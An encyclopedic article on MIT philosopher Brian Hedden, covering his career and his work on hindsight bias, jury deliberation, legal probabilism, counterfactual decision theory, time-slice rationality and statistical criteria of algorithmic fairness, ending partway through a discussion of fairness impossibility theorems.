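# Brian Hedden: a philosopher's career and work, from rationality over time to algorithmic fairness

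## Career and main areas of research

Brian Hedden is a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people ought to form beliefs and make decisions. His main fields are epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given one's beliefs and values. Much of his work is in formal epistemology, which uses mathematical tools, above all probability theory, to study belief and evidence. Since about 2017 he has applied those tools to more practical questions about juries, partisan politics and algorithms. His book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) argues that only the present moment matters to what is rational. He published a paper on statistical tests of algorithmic fairness in 2021 and a paper with the computer scientist Manish Raghavan on many firms using the same hiring algorithm in 2026.

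Hedden has been a professor at MIT since autumn 2025. He left his post at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra that year, so older biographies list him there.

### Posts and dates

Hedden went to Princeton expecting to study electrical engineering. He took an introductory logic course and a course on the history of early modern philosophy, and liked both a great deal, according to Dizikes's (2026) MIT News profile, *Using reason, again and again*. He graduated in philosophy in 2006, worked for a year at an education nonprofit in Nicaragua, and then started a doctorate at MIT.

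Hedden chose MIT to study the philosophy of language, since its linguists and philosophers share a department. His interests changed in the department's lounge, where people kept talking about puzzles in probability, epistemology and decision theory. He gives the building's layout some of the credit, telling Dizikes that "things wouldn't be the same if the building were differently arranged." In 2012 he finished his thesis, three papers on rationality and decision-making. Caspar Hare, Robert Stalnaker and Roger White advised it, and it became the basis of his 2015 book.

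Hedden held a two-year junior research fellowship at Oxford until 2014. He started his first faculty job, at the University of Sydney, in 2015 and moved to ANU about five years later. He was an associate professor there according to a biography for Girona Evidence Week, a conference on legal evidence, and had become a professor by the time the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced his MIT offer in *Hedden from ANU to MIT*. At MIT he has a shared appointment in Linguistics and Philosophy and, through the Schwarzman College of Computing, in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), according to *Meet the 2025 tenured professors* from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences (SHASS).

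On 16 January 2026 he also became co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative of the same college. He succeeded Hare, his former thesis adviser, and shares the job with Nikos Trichakis, a professor of management. SERC dates from 2020. According to MIT SHASS's *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*, SERC publishes case studies twice a year, funds research through seed grants, helps write homework and class exercises on ethics, and runs a program in which students and postdocs work together on ethical problems in computing. Dizikes reports that the program's latest intake was 75 students and that Hedden is trying to develop more courses on SERC's topics. His faculty page, MIT EECS's *Brian Hedden*, links to a February 2026 story about a new interdisciplinary course on rational artificial intelligence,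 but the page does not name the teachers.

### Hindsight bias

Many of Hedden's shorter papers defend something that most experts consider a mistake. "My favourite fallacy is the fallacy fallacy," he writes at the start of *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), meaning the error of calling something a fallacy when it isn't one. The paper defends the tendency to think, once we know how things turned out, that the earlier evidence pointed to that outcome more strongly than we would otherwise have thought. Psychologists have found this tendency in mock jurors who judge whether a railroad should have foreseen a derailment, and in people who judge a therapist whose patient talked about violent thoughts. Those who learn that the patient went on to hurt someone rate the earlier warning signs as stronger.

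Understanding why this might be reasonable requires two ideas that appear throughout Hedden's work. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Conditionalization is the rule that when you learn E, your new credence in H should equal your old credence in H given E, written P(H | E).

Now imagine a rail line that is either risky, with a 0.2 chance of a crash this year, or safe, with a 0.02 chance. (The numbers are invented; Hedden's own railroad case has none.) You can't tell which it is, so you have credence 0.5 in each. Your estimate of the chance of a crash is then

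0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, or 11%.

A train crashes. By conditionalization, your credence that the line was risky becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / 0.11 ≈ 0.91,

and your estimate of what the chance had been all along becomes

0.91 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Your estimate of the earlier danger has risen by more than half, and you have done nothing irrational. The rule isn't biased towards higher estimates either. If the year had passed without a crash, your estimate would have fallen from 11% to about 10%, and the two possible shifts, weighted by their probabilities, cancel exactly. The upward shift looks suspicious because courts mostly hear about the trains that crash. If half of all lines were risky, about 91% of the lines with a crash in their first year would be risky, and a juror who stuck at 11% would underrate the danger of the lines that end up in court.

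A juror in a negligence case has to judge how strongly the company's evidence pointed to a crash, which is slightly different from the chance of a crash. Hedden defines hindsight bias in terms of this evidential support. ES(H) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available beforehand supported the outcome H. You show hindsight bias if your expectation of ES(H) is higher given that H is true than it was before you knew. Hedden has two reasons for thinking that it often should be higher.

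One is that jurors rarely have all of the evidence. A long-time railroad employee has seen and heard things that no briefing can convey, and a derailment is a clue to what those things were. This requires only that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. (If you knew that a demon was planting misleading evidence, Hedden notes, you should draw the opposite conclusion.)

The other reason is that you can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. Suppose you have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write down one step of the statistics. One way of doing the calculation gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. You split your credence evenly between the two, and then you hear that an exposed person has the cancer. Surely you should now think that 0.999 was the right answer, and conditionalization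 does raise your credence in it from 0.5 to 0.999.

The obvious objection is that a perfectly rational person would never have been unsure what her evidence supports, because an ideal reasoner would have worked that out by reasoning alone. Hedden takes this seriously and doesn't claim to have a conclusive answer. He replies that flawless logic may not settle how to weigh, say, a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. He also borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a perfect reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable logical slips in 99% of people. She ought to doubt her proof, even though it is sound. If the objection works anyway, ordinary people can be faulted only for lacking logical omniscience, which nobody thought they had.

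It is a theorem that if learning B should raise your credence in A, then learning A should raise your credence in B. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) used this symmetry to argue that nearly every piece of evidence is partly evidence about what your evidence supports.

Hedden's defence covers only part of what psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), includes distorted memories, beliefs about how likely the event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. The defence fits beliefs about likelihood best. It does not justify someone who wrote down 11% before the crash and later insists the figure was 18%. Beliefs about one's own foresight are a mixed case. Hedden argues in a footnote that the outcome is also evidence of how confident people would have been beforehand, since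 most people's confidence roughly follows their evidence. But this does not justify someone who failed to foresee the event and now claims to have known.

Hedden grants that people can shift their estimates too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Finding that informed subjects give higher estimates than uninformed ones doesn't show whether the shift is justified or excessive. This weakens the standard charge of irrationality, but it also means that Hedden hasn't shown that real jurors shift by the right amount. Some legal scholars want to hide the outcome from jurors, or to give the decision to judges or experts. Hedden warns that such reforms may be a step in the wrong direction.

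### Juries

In *Should Juries Deliberate?* (2017), Hedden argues that juries should stop reaching verdicts through discussion. As far as he knows, they do so in every jurisdiction that has juries.

His theoretical argument starts from a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' judgments are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If three jurors each get the verdict right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. With eleven such jurors, the figure is about 92%. But if two of the three jurors follow whoever speaks first, the jury is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single juror.

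Even jurors who never speak to each other have heard the same evidence, so if it is misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake. Hedden's answer relies on work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. When jurors share evidence, enlarging the jury doesn't bring it ever closer to certainty about guilt, but it does make the jury ever more likely to read the evidence correctly, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Reading the evidence is arguably a juror's job anyway, since a juror who privately believes the defendant is guilty but thinks the admissible evidence is too weak ought to acquit.

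The best argument for deliberation, which Hedden concedes is open, is that talking might make each juror more accurate, so Condorcet's theorem doesn't show that silent juries beat talking ones. In the example above, three jurors who always end up agreeing would do better than three independent ones if discussion raised their accuracy from 70% to anything over 78.4%. This could happen if jurors remind each other of missed testimony, share knowledge of how a building site works, or explain what the standard of proof means. Hedden cites a study of mock juries in which deliberation improved memory only slightly, but raised jurors' confidence whether or not they were right. *Should Jurors Deliberate?* (Guha 2017) models jurors who can choose to make a burdensome effort to get their own decision right. If the burden is not too great, deliberation gives better verdicts above a certain jury size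 and worse ones below it. This is awkward for Hedden, who considers it an advantage of silent juries that they could be much larger.

He regards the question as empirical, and most of his evidence concerns pressure to conform. In a study of about 3,500 real jurors in four American cities, 38% of juries had at least one member who went along with the verdict but would privately have voted the other way. Hedden admits that some of them may just have wanted to go home. In experiments with mock civil juries, discussion made awards of punitive damages less predictable, and 27% of the juries that awarded money settled on a sum at least as high as any member had favored beforehand. Hedden suspects that discussion makes criminal verdicts less predictable too, but this is a guess, since criminal juries choose only between guilty and not guilty, while damages have no upper limit.

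Hedden considers replacing jury deliberation with a secret ballot, an average of the jurors' credences in guilt, or the Delphi method, in which jurors give anonymous judgments, see a summary of everybody's answers and then judge again. All three would be hard to combine with a unanimity rule, so he would drop that rule as well. In *Waiving Jury Deliberation*, Poama (2020) draws a milder conclusion from the same uncertainty about whether deliberation is reliable, arguing that it should be kept but that the defendant should be allowed to waive it.

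### Standards of proof

If jurors reported credences, a court would need a threshold for conviction. Legal probabilism is the view that standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" are best understood as probabilities, and Hedden and Colyvan (2019) offer what they call a qualified defence of it in *Legal Probabilism*. One worry is that any threshold would be arbitrary. In the jury paper, Hedden answers that it should depend on how bad we think the different mistakes are, which can be worked out using expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a correct verdict does no harm and convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting has the higher expected utility only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95. That is close to the number legal scholars give for "reasonable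 doubt" when pressed. If the ratio is ten to one, the threshold falls to about 0.91. The harder problem for legal probabilism is purely statistical evidence. If 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard joined a riot, a prisoner picked at random is guilty with probability 0.99, yet most people who have considered such cases think it would be wrong to convict on that basis alone. A defender of legal probabilism has to explain this reluctance away or find a version of the view that respects it.

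### Counterfactual decision theory

Expected utility leaves open which probabilities to use when you compare your options. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden says that you should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if you performed it. The value of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A □→ O) × V(O), where A □→ O means "if A were done, O would result" and V(O) is how much you value O. Most philosophers treat this as one way of writing down causal decision theory, on which you should judge acts by what they cause. Hedden thinks the two theories can give different advice. Suppose you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Let the broken window have a value of 10 and the effort a value of −1. If you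 count only what your act causes, throwing gets 9 and standing still gets 0, so you should throw. If you count what would happen, throwing gets 9 and standing still gets 10, because the window breaks anyway, so you should stand still. Hedden thinks the theories also differ when an act constitutes a good outcome instead of causing it (as when you simply want to dance), and in a deterministic world, where a different choice would have required a different past or different laws of nature, though no choice can cause either.

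Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, agrees that you should leave the rock in your hand but argues that no causal decision theorist has to disagree. He finds that the theory's founders, from Stalnaker (Hedden's thesis adviser) to David Lewis and James Joyce, all accepted a formulation in terms of what would happen. On his reading, the "causal" in the name refers to what your choice influences. Throwing the rock would cause the break, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks, so the founders' theory gives the same advice as Hedden's.

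Gallow's argument about history is stronger than Hedden's, and it removes much of the contrast in Hedden's title without changing the verdict about the window. Hedden's one remaining disagreement with Lewis concerns cases where there may be no fact about what would have happened. Lewis assumed, with misgivings, that there is always at least a fact about what the chances would have been. Hedden is inclined to think that there is always a fact about the outcome, but holds that anyone who doubts this should doubt the facts about chances too. Joyce makes it easy to doubt those facts by asking what the chances would have been of your daughter becoming a dentist if you had had one more child than you ever will.

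## The book Reasons without Persons and its view of rationality over time

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden argues that there are no diachronic norms, which are requirements that a rational person's attitudes fit together over time. Most people think there are such requirements. They think, for example, that you should stick to a plan unless something changes, and that you shouldn't abandon a belief if you have learned nothing that bears on it. On Hedden's view, it is time-slices that are rational or irrational. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment, with the evidence and attitudes they have then. "So there's me now, me yesterday, me next year," he told Dizikes, and rationality concerns each of them separately.

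*Time-Slice Rationality*, an article from the same year, illustrates the view with two cases. In the first, a physicist called Fickle Frank believes in many universes at breakfast, switches to the Copenhagen interpretation by mid-morning and has a third theory at lunch, though he has learned nothing new. In the second, a conference hall in Frankfurt is full of physicists who hold the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the others don't, which suggests that rationality requires you to be consistent with your past self but not with other people. Hedden replies that the physicists can rationally disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they would have to agree too.

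His theory has two principles. Synchronicity is the claim that "all requirements of rationality are synchronic", so what you ought to believe or do now never depends directly on your attitudes at other times. It can depend on them indirectly, since your past shapes your present state of mind. Impartiality, which Hedden also describes as the idea that rationality is impersonal, is the claim that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should "play the same role as your beliefs about what attitudes other people have."

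The book's title alludes to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that personal identity matters much less than we assume, and that psychological continuity, the chains of memory, belief and intention that connect you to your later self, matters instead. Hedden borrows several of Parfit's thought experiments but goes further by removing both personal identity and psychological continuity from the basic rules of rationality. He returned to Parfit in *Introduction to Part II* (2020), a critical summary of the part of Parfit's book about reasons and time.

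### Duplicates and lost memories

Hedden's main argument uses one of the borrowed cases. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporizes it and creates two exact copies, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has survived as Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

Suppose Lefty learns something new. Conditionalization tells her to update her own earlier credences on this evidence. If she is the same person as Pre, she must start from Pre's credences. If she isn't, she has no earlier credences and can start from any that are rationally permissible. We would therefore have to settle whether she is Pre before we could say what she should believe, even about tomorrow's weather. Hedden finds this implausible, because he thinks we only need to know what evidence she has.

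An obvious repair is to replace identity with psychological continuity, which both copies have with Pre. Hedden points out that continuity comes in degrees, and he doubts that anyone could write a formula for how strongly your old credences should constrain you at each degree. He also asks why continuity should matter at all. Being continuous with someone usually isn't evidence about the weather, and neither is being identical to her.

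His other argument rests on internalism, here the mild view that what you ought to believe depends only on your state of mind. Hedden takes your perspective on the world to be your *present* state of mind, so a past that has left no trace there can't make a difference. He uses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, your memory of the trip will vanish as you arrive, and a false memory of the mountains will replace it. In fact you go by the mountains. On the way you can see them, so you are certain of your route. Once you have arrived, though, you know that you would seem to remember mountains either way, and your credence that you really saw them should be

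(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Conditionalization can't produce this drop, because it changes your credences only when you learn something. You learn nothing relevant on arrival, so it would leave you certain.

Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. You are sure that you had cereal this morning, and under conditionalization you should still be sure in ten years, when you no longer remember it. A defender could answer that the rule covers only gains in evidence, not losses. Hedden replies that we would then need another rule for losses, while his single rule covers both. This is a good argument against conditionalization as a complete theory, but a weaker one against diachronic norms in general. Michael Titelbaum has built a diachronic theory that deals with forgetting, and Hedden responds, in a footnote, only that his own proposal is simpler and better motivated.

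### Deferring to your future self

A reflection principle is a requirement to defer to the beliefs you expect to have later. In Bas van Fraassen's version, where P₀ is your credence now and P₁ your credence later,

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

It is often sensible to believe now what you expect to believe later. If you know that your blood test results will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic already. But if you expect to get drunk tonight and believe, while drunk, that you can drive home safely, you shouldn't believe it now. And if you expect to be unsure in ten years whether you ate cereal today, that is no reason to doubt that you are eating it now, with the bowl in front of you.

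Defenders of reflection add an exception for times when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden thinks the amended principle is true but oddly narrow. You should often defer to your past self too, who knew what was in the bowl, and to a weather forecaster, who has more data than you and more skill in reading it. He therefore proposes Expert Deference, the principle that your credence in H should be n on the supposition that an expert has credence n in H. An expert is someone who you believe has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Your future self meets this definition only some of the time.

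If Alice and Bob are both experts, and she gives rain a probability of 0.5 while he gives it 0.75, you can't match both. Hedden answers that you could never be certain that two experts disagreed like this. Experts know everything you know, so Alice and Bob would each know the other's credence, know that the other knew theirs, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people in this position must agree if they started from the same credences, and Hedden thinks that rational people do.

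This doesn't cover cases where you are unsure what the experts think. For those, Hedden adapts a proof that needs strong assumptions, one of which is that the expert's possible bodies of evidence never overlap. A case from Timothy Williamson shows what happens without that assumption. There are three possibilities, A, B and C, and you give each a credence of 1/3. If A is true you will learn "A or C", if B is true you will learn "B or C", and if C is true you will learn C. Your later credence in "A or B" will therefore be 1/2 if A or B is true and 0 if C is true. So if you suppose that it will be 1/2, you should now be certain of "A or B", whereas reflection and Expert Deference both require a credence of 1/2. Hedden accepts this. He claims that either both principles are correct or neither is, so whatever is right about deferring to yourself is really a point about deferring to experts.

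### The sure-loss objection

The best-known argument for conditionalization and reflection is that anyone who violates them can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose that on Monday your credence in H is 0.5, and you sell for $0.50 a bet that pays $1 if H is true. On Tuesday, with no new evidence, your credence is 0.8, and you buy the bet back for $0.80. Each price was fair given your credence at the time. But if H is true, the $1 you owe and the $1 you are owed cancel, and if H is false, neither is due, so you lose $0.30 either way.

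If your credence had dropped to 0.2 instead, the same two trades at fair prices would have made you $0.30. A bookie who wants a guaranteed profit has to know which way your credence will move. In David Lewis's argument for conditionalization, the bookie does know this, and Hedden works through an example. Your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your credence in H will be 0.65. The bookie offers you two bets now and a third if E turns out to be true.

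| | E and H | E and not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero when you are offered it, so you will accept each one if the bookie adds a cent to the deal. You then lose about $5 whatever happens.

Hedden accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows any irrationality. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 in H and Ben has 0.8. A bookie can buy a bet that pays $1 if H is true from Ann for $0.50, sell it to Ben for $0.80 and keep $0.30 whatever happens. This doesn't show that Ann or Ben is irrational, since they may have different evidence. To call your Monday and Tuesday selves irrational on the same grounds, you have to assume that time-slices of one person must coordinate in a way that two people needn't, and Hedden denies this.

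He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would rather neither defect than both defect. The Monday and Tuesday trades fit this pattern if the bookie pays you an extra cent for each. On Monday you think selling the bet earns you a cent and buying it back would cost you about 30 cents. On Tuesday you think buying it back earns you a cent and Monday's sale cost you about 30 cents. Your Monday and Tuesday selves each expect to gain by trading, whatever the other does, but each would prefer no trades to two.

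The rest of the reply comes from Hedden's theory of options, which he set out in his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), and developed in print in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013). Suppose you reach a swollen creek that you could cross, but you seriously doubt that you can. It would be strange to call you irrational for looking for another way over. Hedden concludes that your options must be things you can do and believe you can do, and that they must depend only on your beliefs and desires. He thinks only decisions qualify. On Monday you can decide to refuse Tuesday's offer, but the refusal is up to your Tuesday self. "Sell on Monday and buy on Tuesday" was never one of your options, so it can't be something you ought to have avoided.

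The thesis applies this to Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does both, the gifts cancel out and he has wasted $100,000, though each gift makes sense to him when he makes it. Hedden finds no irrationality in this unless the young man believes he can bind his older self. In that case he ought to decide to give to the left and never to the right, and if he doesn't, his mistake is in that one decision.

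In the Monday and Tuesday example, your evidence didn't change. Hedden thinks a body of evidence permits only one credence, so he has to agree that you were irrational on at least one of the two days. Unlike his opponents, he explains the loss as a symptom of a bad credence, and Ann and Ben would deserve the same criticism if they shared all their evidence. But if your credence changed because you had forgotten something, you could lose the $0.30 without having made any mistake.

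It also matters how the bookie makes the offers. If the bookie makes Tuesday's offer only to people who sold on Monday, and you can foresee it, you should refuse to sell. Ordinary foresight is then enough to avoid the loss, without a diachronic norm. The bookie can exploit you only if both offers will come whatever you do on Monday or you fail to predict your own change of mind.

You might object that prisoners don't care about each other, while you do care about yourself on Tuesday. Hedden answers that your two selves want the same thing but disagree about how to get it, so extra concern wouldn't help. That seems right, but it only blocks an argument for diachronic norms. The case against them still depends on the cases of duplicates and lost memories.

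Some sequences of choices still look foolish, such as paying a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, suggests that this is because we all want to be able to tell a flattering story about ourselves. If you put a $50 voucher in a box with a beach vacation, then change your mind and take the box with a ski trip, you look irrational, because you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach. If you instead bet the voucher on which box held the better prize and a die roll went against you, you would lose the same $50 but look merely unlucky. On this account, the foolish-looking choice goes against something you want at the time, so a synchronic norm is enough to condemn it. Doody admits that the explanation doesn't apply to an alien with no social desires, whose behavior would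 seem just as odd to us, but argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such a creature.

### One rational response to the evidence

Because Hedden rejects diachronic norms, he needs another way to explain what is wrong with Fickle Frank. He relies on Uniqueness, the claim that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so at most one of his theories can be rational.

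Hedden proposes replacing conditionalization with Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be the one rational prior, a function giving the probability that each claim deserves before any evidence comes in. If your total evidence now is E, your credence in H now should be P(H | E). This rule doesn't depend on your earlier beliefs. Still, if your evidence grows from E₁ to "E₁ and E₂", your credence should move from P(H | E₁) to P(H | E₁ and E₂), as the old rule also requires. The two rules differ only when you lose evidence. In Shangri La, the new rule gives 0.5 because your present evidence fits both routes equally well.

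Many philosophers reject Uniqueness because they think reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently, as the members of a divided jury seem to. Hedden replies that jurors bring different memories and background knowledge to the trial, so they don't share their *total* evidence. He adds that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable by ordinary standards. His positive argument, from arbitrariness, is that if several states of belief were permissible, you would have to regard your own as a historical accident, and he thinks a rational person can't see her beliefs that way.

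It is much harder to say what makes one prior the right one. Hedden acknowledges that attempts to derive it from a few formal rules have failed. He appeals instead to substantive standards, such as simplicity and explanatory power. These can conflict, and there may be no correct way to balance them. In that case, he suggests, you should adopt the whole set of reasonable priors and have imprecise credences. This makes Uniqueness easier to believe, but it also means that there will often be no precise credence that the evidence supports.

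In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) raises a different problem. Uniqueness implies that Frank is irrational only if his evidence stays the same while his beliefs change. If your beliefs are part of your evidence, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do. If your evidence is only what you are experiencing at this instant, there is too little of it to justify much. Hedden leaves open what evidence is to keep his view compatible with several theories, but Podgorski argues that he can't do this and also claim to have explained why Frank is irrational.

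As *Reasons without humans* (Lenman 2017) explains, the book extends Uniqueness to preferences. Given your evidence, there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences, meaning preferences between complete ways the world could be. In the article, Hedden had found uniqueness less plausible for preferences, since nobody is rationally required to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The two positions are consistent if ice cream matters only through its effects on something else, such as how much people enjoy themselves.

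### Critics and replies

Salvat (2016) and a contributor to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews were among the book's early reviewers. The latter focuses on the example of Capricious Carrie, a student who wants a degree but decides on medicine one day, journalism another and biology after that. Hedden thinks his theory can explain why she is irrational. The reviewer disagrees, because on any given day Carrie has a definite plan that fits her wish for a degree. But the reviewer is not sure this is a defect in the theory, since Carrie may be indecisive rather than irrational. Uniqueness about preferences would give Hedden an answer in some cases. If one subject is best for Carrie given her evidence, she is wrong on the days when she prefers another. If the subjects are equally good, she is not irrational on Hedden's theory, and the reviewer's diagnosis of indecisiveness looks right.

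Podgorski's main argument is that diachronic norms could exist even if Synchronicity is true. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because it isn't moving at any single instant. His mistake was to assume that whatever is true of the arrow's flight must be true at some instant of it. Likewise, even if your evidence at each moment settles what you should believe at that moment, there may be further norms for things that take time, such as reasoning. Podgorski thinks this also solves the problem of the duplicates, because norms for reasoning apply wherever one mental state causes another in the right way, and we can trace those causes without deciding who is identical to whom.

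Podgorski imagines two women struck by lightning. The first receives a piece of evidence and is halfway through reasoning to a conclusion when the lightning makes her forget it all. At that moment, lightning happens to put the second woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through the same reasoning, and she completes it. Together, the two halves match an ordinary episode of reasoning moment by moment, yet neither woman has formed a belief in response to evidence. Podgorski concludes that we can't assess reasoning by looking at its moments one at a time.

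In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden finds Podgorski's particular cases unconvincing but grants that the general challenge might justify norms for processes like reasoning. He insists that any such norms would be derivative, so that a way of reasoning is rational only to the extent that it tends to lead people to attitudes that meet the synchronic requirements. This concession replaces the claim that there are no diachronic norms with the claim that there are no *fundamental* ones, which is easier to defend and less surprising. Podgorski pressed the point about time in *Rational Delay* (2017). People always need a moment to respond to new reasons, and a norm that requires their beliefs to match their evidence at every instant doesn't allow for this. He argues that the most natural diachronic norms have the same problem, so the delay doesn't favor either side.

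In 2017 the journal *Analysis* published a symposium on the book, with papers by Döring and Eker, Snedegar, and Lenman, and replies by Hedden. Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that we need at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. For example, if you have decided to spend August in Italy, you eventually have to work out how to get there. Snedegar also explores how a synchronic theory might account for this. The wider question of whether rationality includes diachronic norms is still open. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, observes that philosophers who understand rationality as a set of requirements typically favor requirements on attitudes at a single time, and offers an account of rationality across times.

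Lenman, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, is the harshest of these critics. He accuses Hedden of a tendency to "idealise like crazy and outsource almost everything." His main example of the idealising is Expert Deference. He argues that the principle never applies, because nobody is perfectly rational and so there are no experts in Hedden's sense. Hedden says in the book that deferring to real experts will roughly approximate the ideal rule. Lenman doubts that this means anything when the ideal is so remote, and the book offers no way to measure how far a real forecaster falls short of it.

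Lenman uses "outsourcing" to mean that Hedden treats stable intentions, good memory and even reasoning itself as useful aids that rationality doesn't strictly require. Lenman imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs at random but happens, throughout her life, to believe exactly what her evidence supports. She meets Hedden's standard perfectly, but she obviously isn't rational. Hedden could reply with his distinction between what your evidence supports and whether you hold a belief *because* of that evidence. In the article, he suggests that the second depends on your present dispositions, such as what you would believe if your evidence were different. Professor Lucky could believe anything at all, whatever her evidence, so she fails that test at every moment of her life.

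## The 2021 argument about statistical tests of algorithmic fairness

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hedden asks how we can tell whether a predictive algorithm is unfair to people because of their race, gender or other group. A popular answer is to use statistical criteria of fairness, which require some relation between predictions and actual outcomes to be the same for every group. Hedden examines eleven of these criteria and argues that none except calibration within groups is necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm can violate the other ten at once.

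The paper dates from Hedden's years in Australia, when, Dizikes reports, he began working on applied topics more often. An earlier version appeared as *How (Not) to Test for Algorithmic Bias*, a guest post on Stranger Apologies, the blog of his co-author Kevin Dorst. The post received its first reader comment on 23 August 2020, and the education newsletter downes.ca (2020) listed it two days later. Hedden signed it from the University of Sydney, so he presumably wrote it before moving to ANU. He doesn't explain in the post or the paper what drew him to the subject, and Dizikes doesn't mention this work.

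Hedden agrees that algorithms can be biased, but he objects to how people test for bias. When the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms could be biased, a conservative writer mocked the idea that something driven by math could be racist. Hedden writes in the post that she was clearly right.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its questionnaire covers prior arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not race.

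In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS's predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated about 45% of Black people as high-risk but only about 23% of white people. Among those who were rearrested, it had given low ratings to a larger share of white people than Black people. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

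Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool, pointing out that among people with the same score, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. These findings are compatible because each side used a different test.

ProPublica compared error rates. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (here, people who don't reoffend) that the algorithm predicts to be positive. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it predicts to be negative. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for every group.

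Flores and his co-authors used a form of calibration. A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that an algorithm gives a person, read as the probability of the predicted outcome. Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, a fraction x of the people with risk score x have the predicted outcome. If 70% of white defendants with a score of 0.7 reoffended but only 50% of Black defendants with that score did, a judge who took the score literally would overestimate the risk that those Black defendants would reoffend.

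### Why the tests conflict

An algorithm usually can't pass all of these tests when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of members who actually have the predicted outcome. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 80% of positive predictions are right and the algorithm misses 20% of actual positives.

If the first group has a base rate of 50%, the algorithm identifies 40 of its 50 reoffenders. Those 40 are 80% of the people it flags, so it also flags 10 of the 50 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. If the second group has a base rate of 20%, the algorithm identifies 16 of 20 reoffenders and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80 people, which is only 5%. In general, if b is the base rate, v the share of positive predictions that are right and m the share of actual positives that the algorithm misses,

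false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose an algorithm's positive predictions are right equally often for two groups, and it misses the same share of actual positives in each. If the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless every positive prediction is right. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no algorithm can equalize all three measures across groups unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

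Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who later wrote the 2026 hiring paper with Hedden, had proved a similar theorem for risk scores in 2016. They combined calibration within groups with two further requirements. The average score of actual positives must be the same in every group, and so must the average score of actual negatives. Call these averages s and t. In a calibrated algorithm, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

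b × s + (1 − b) × t = b, or equivalently t = b × (1 − s + t).

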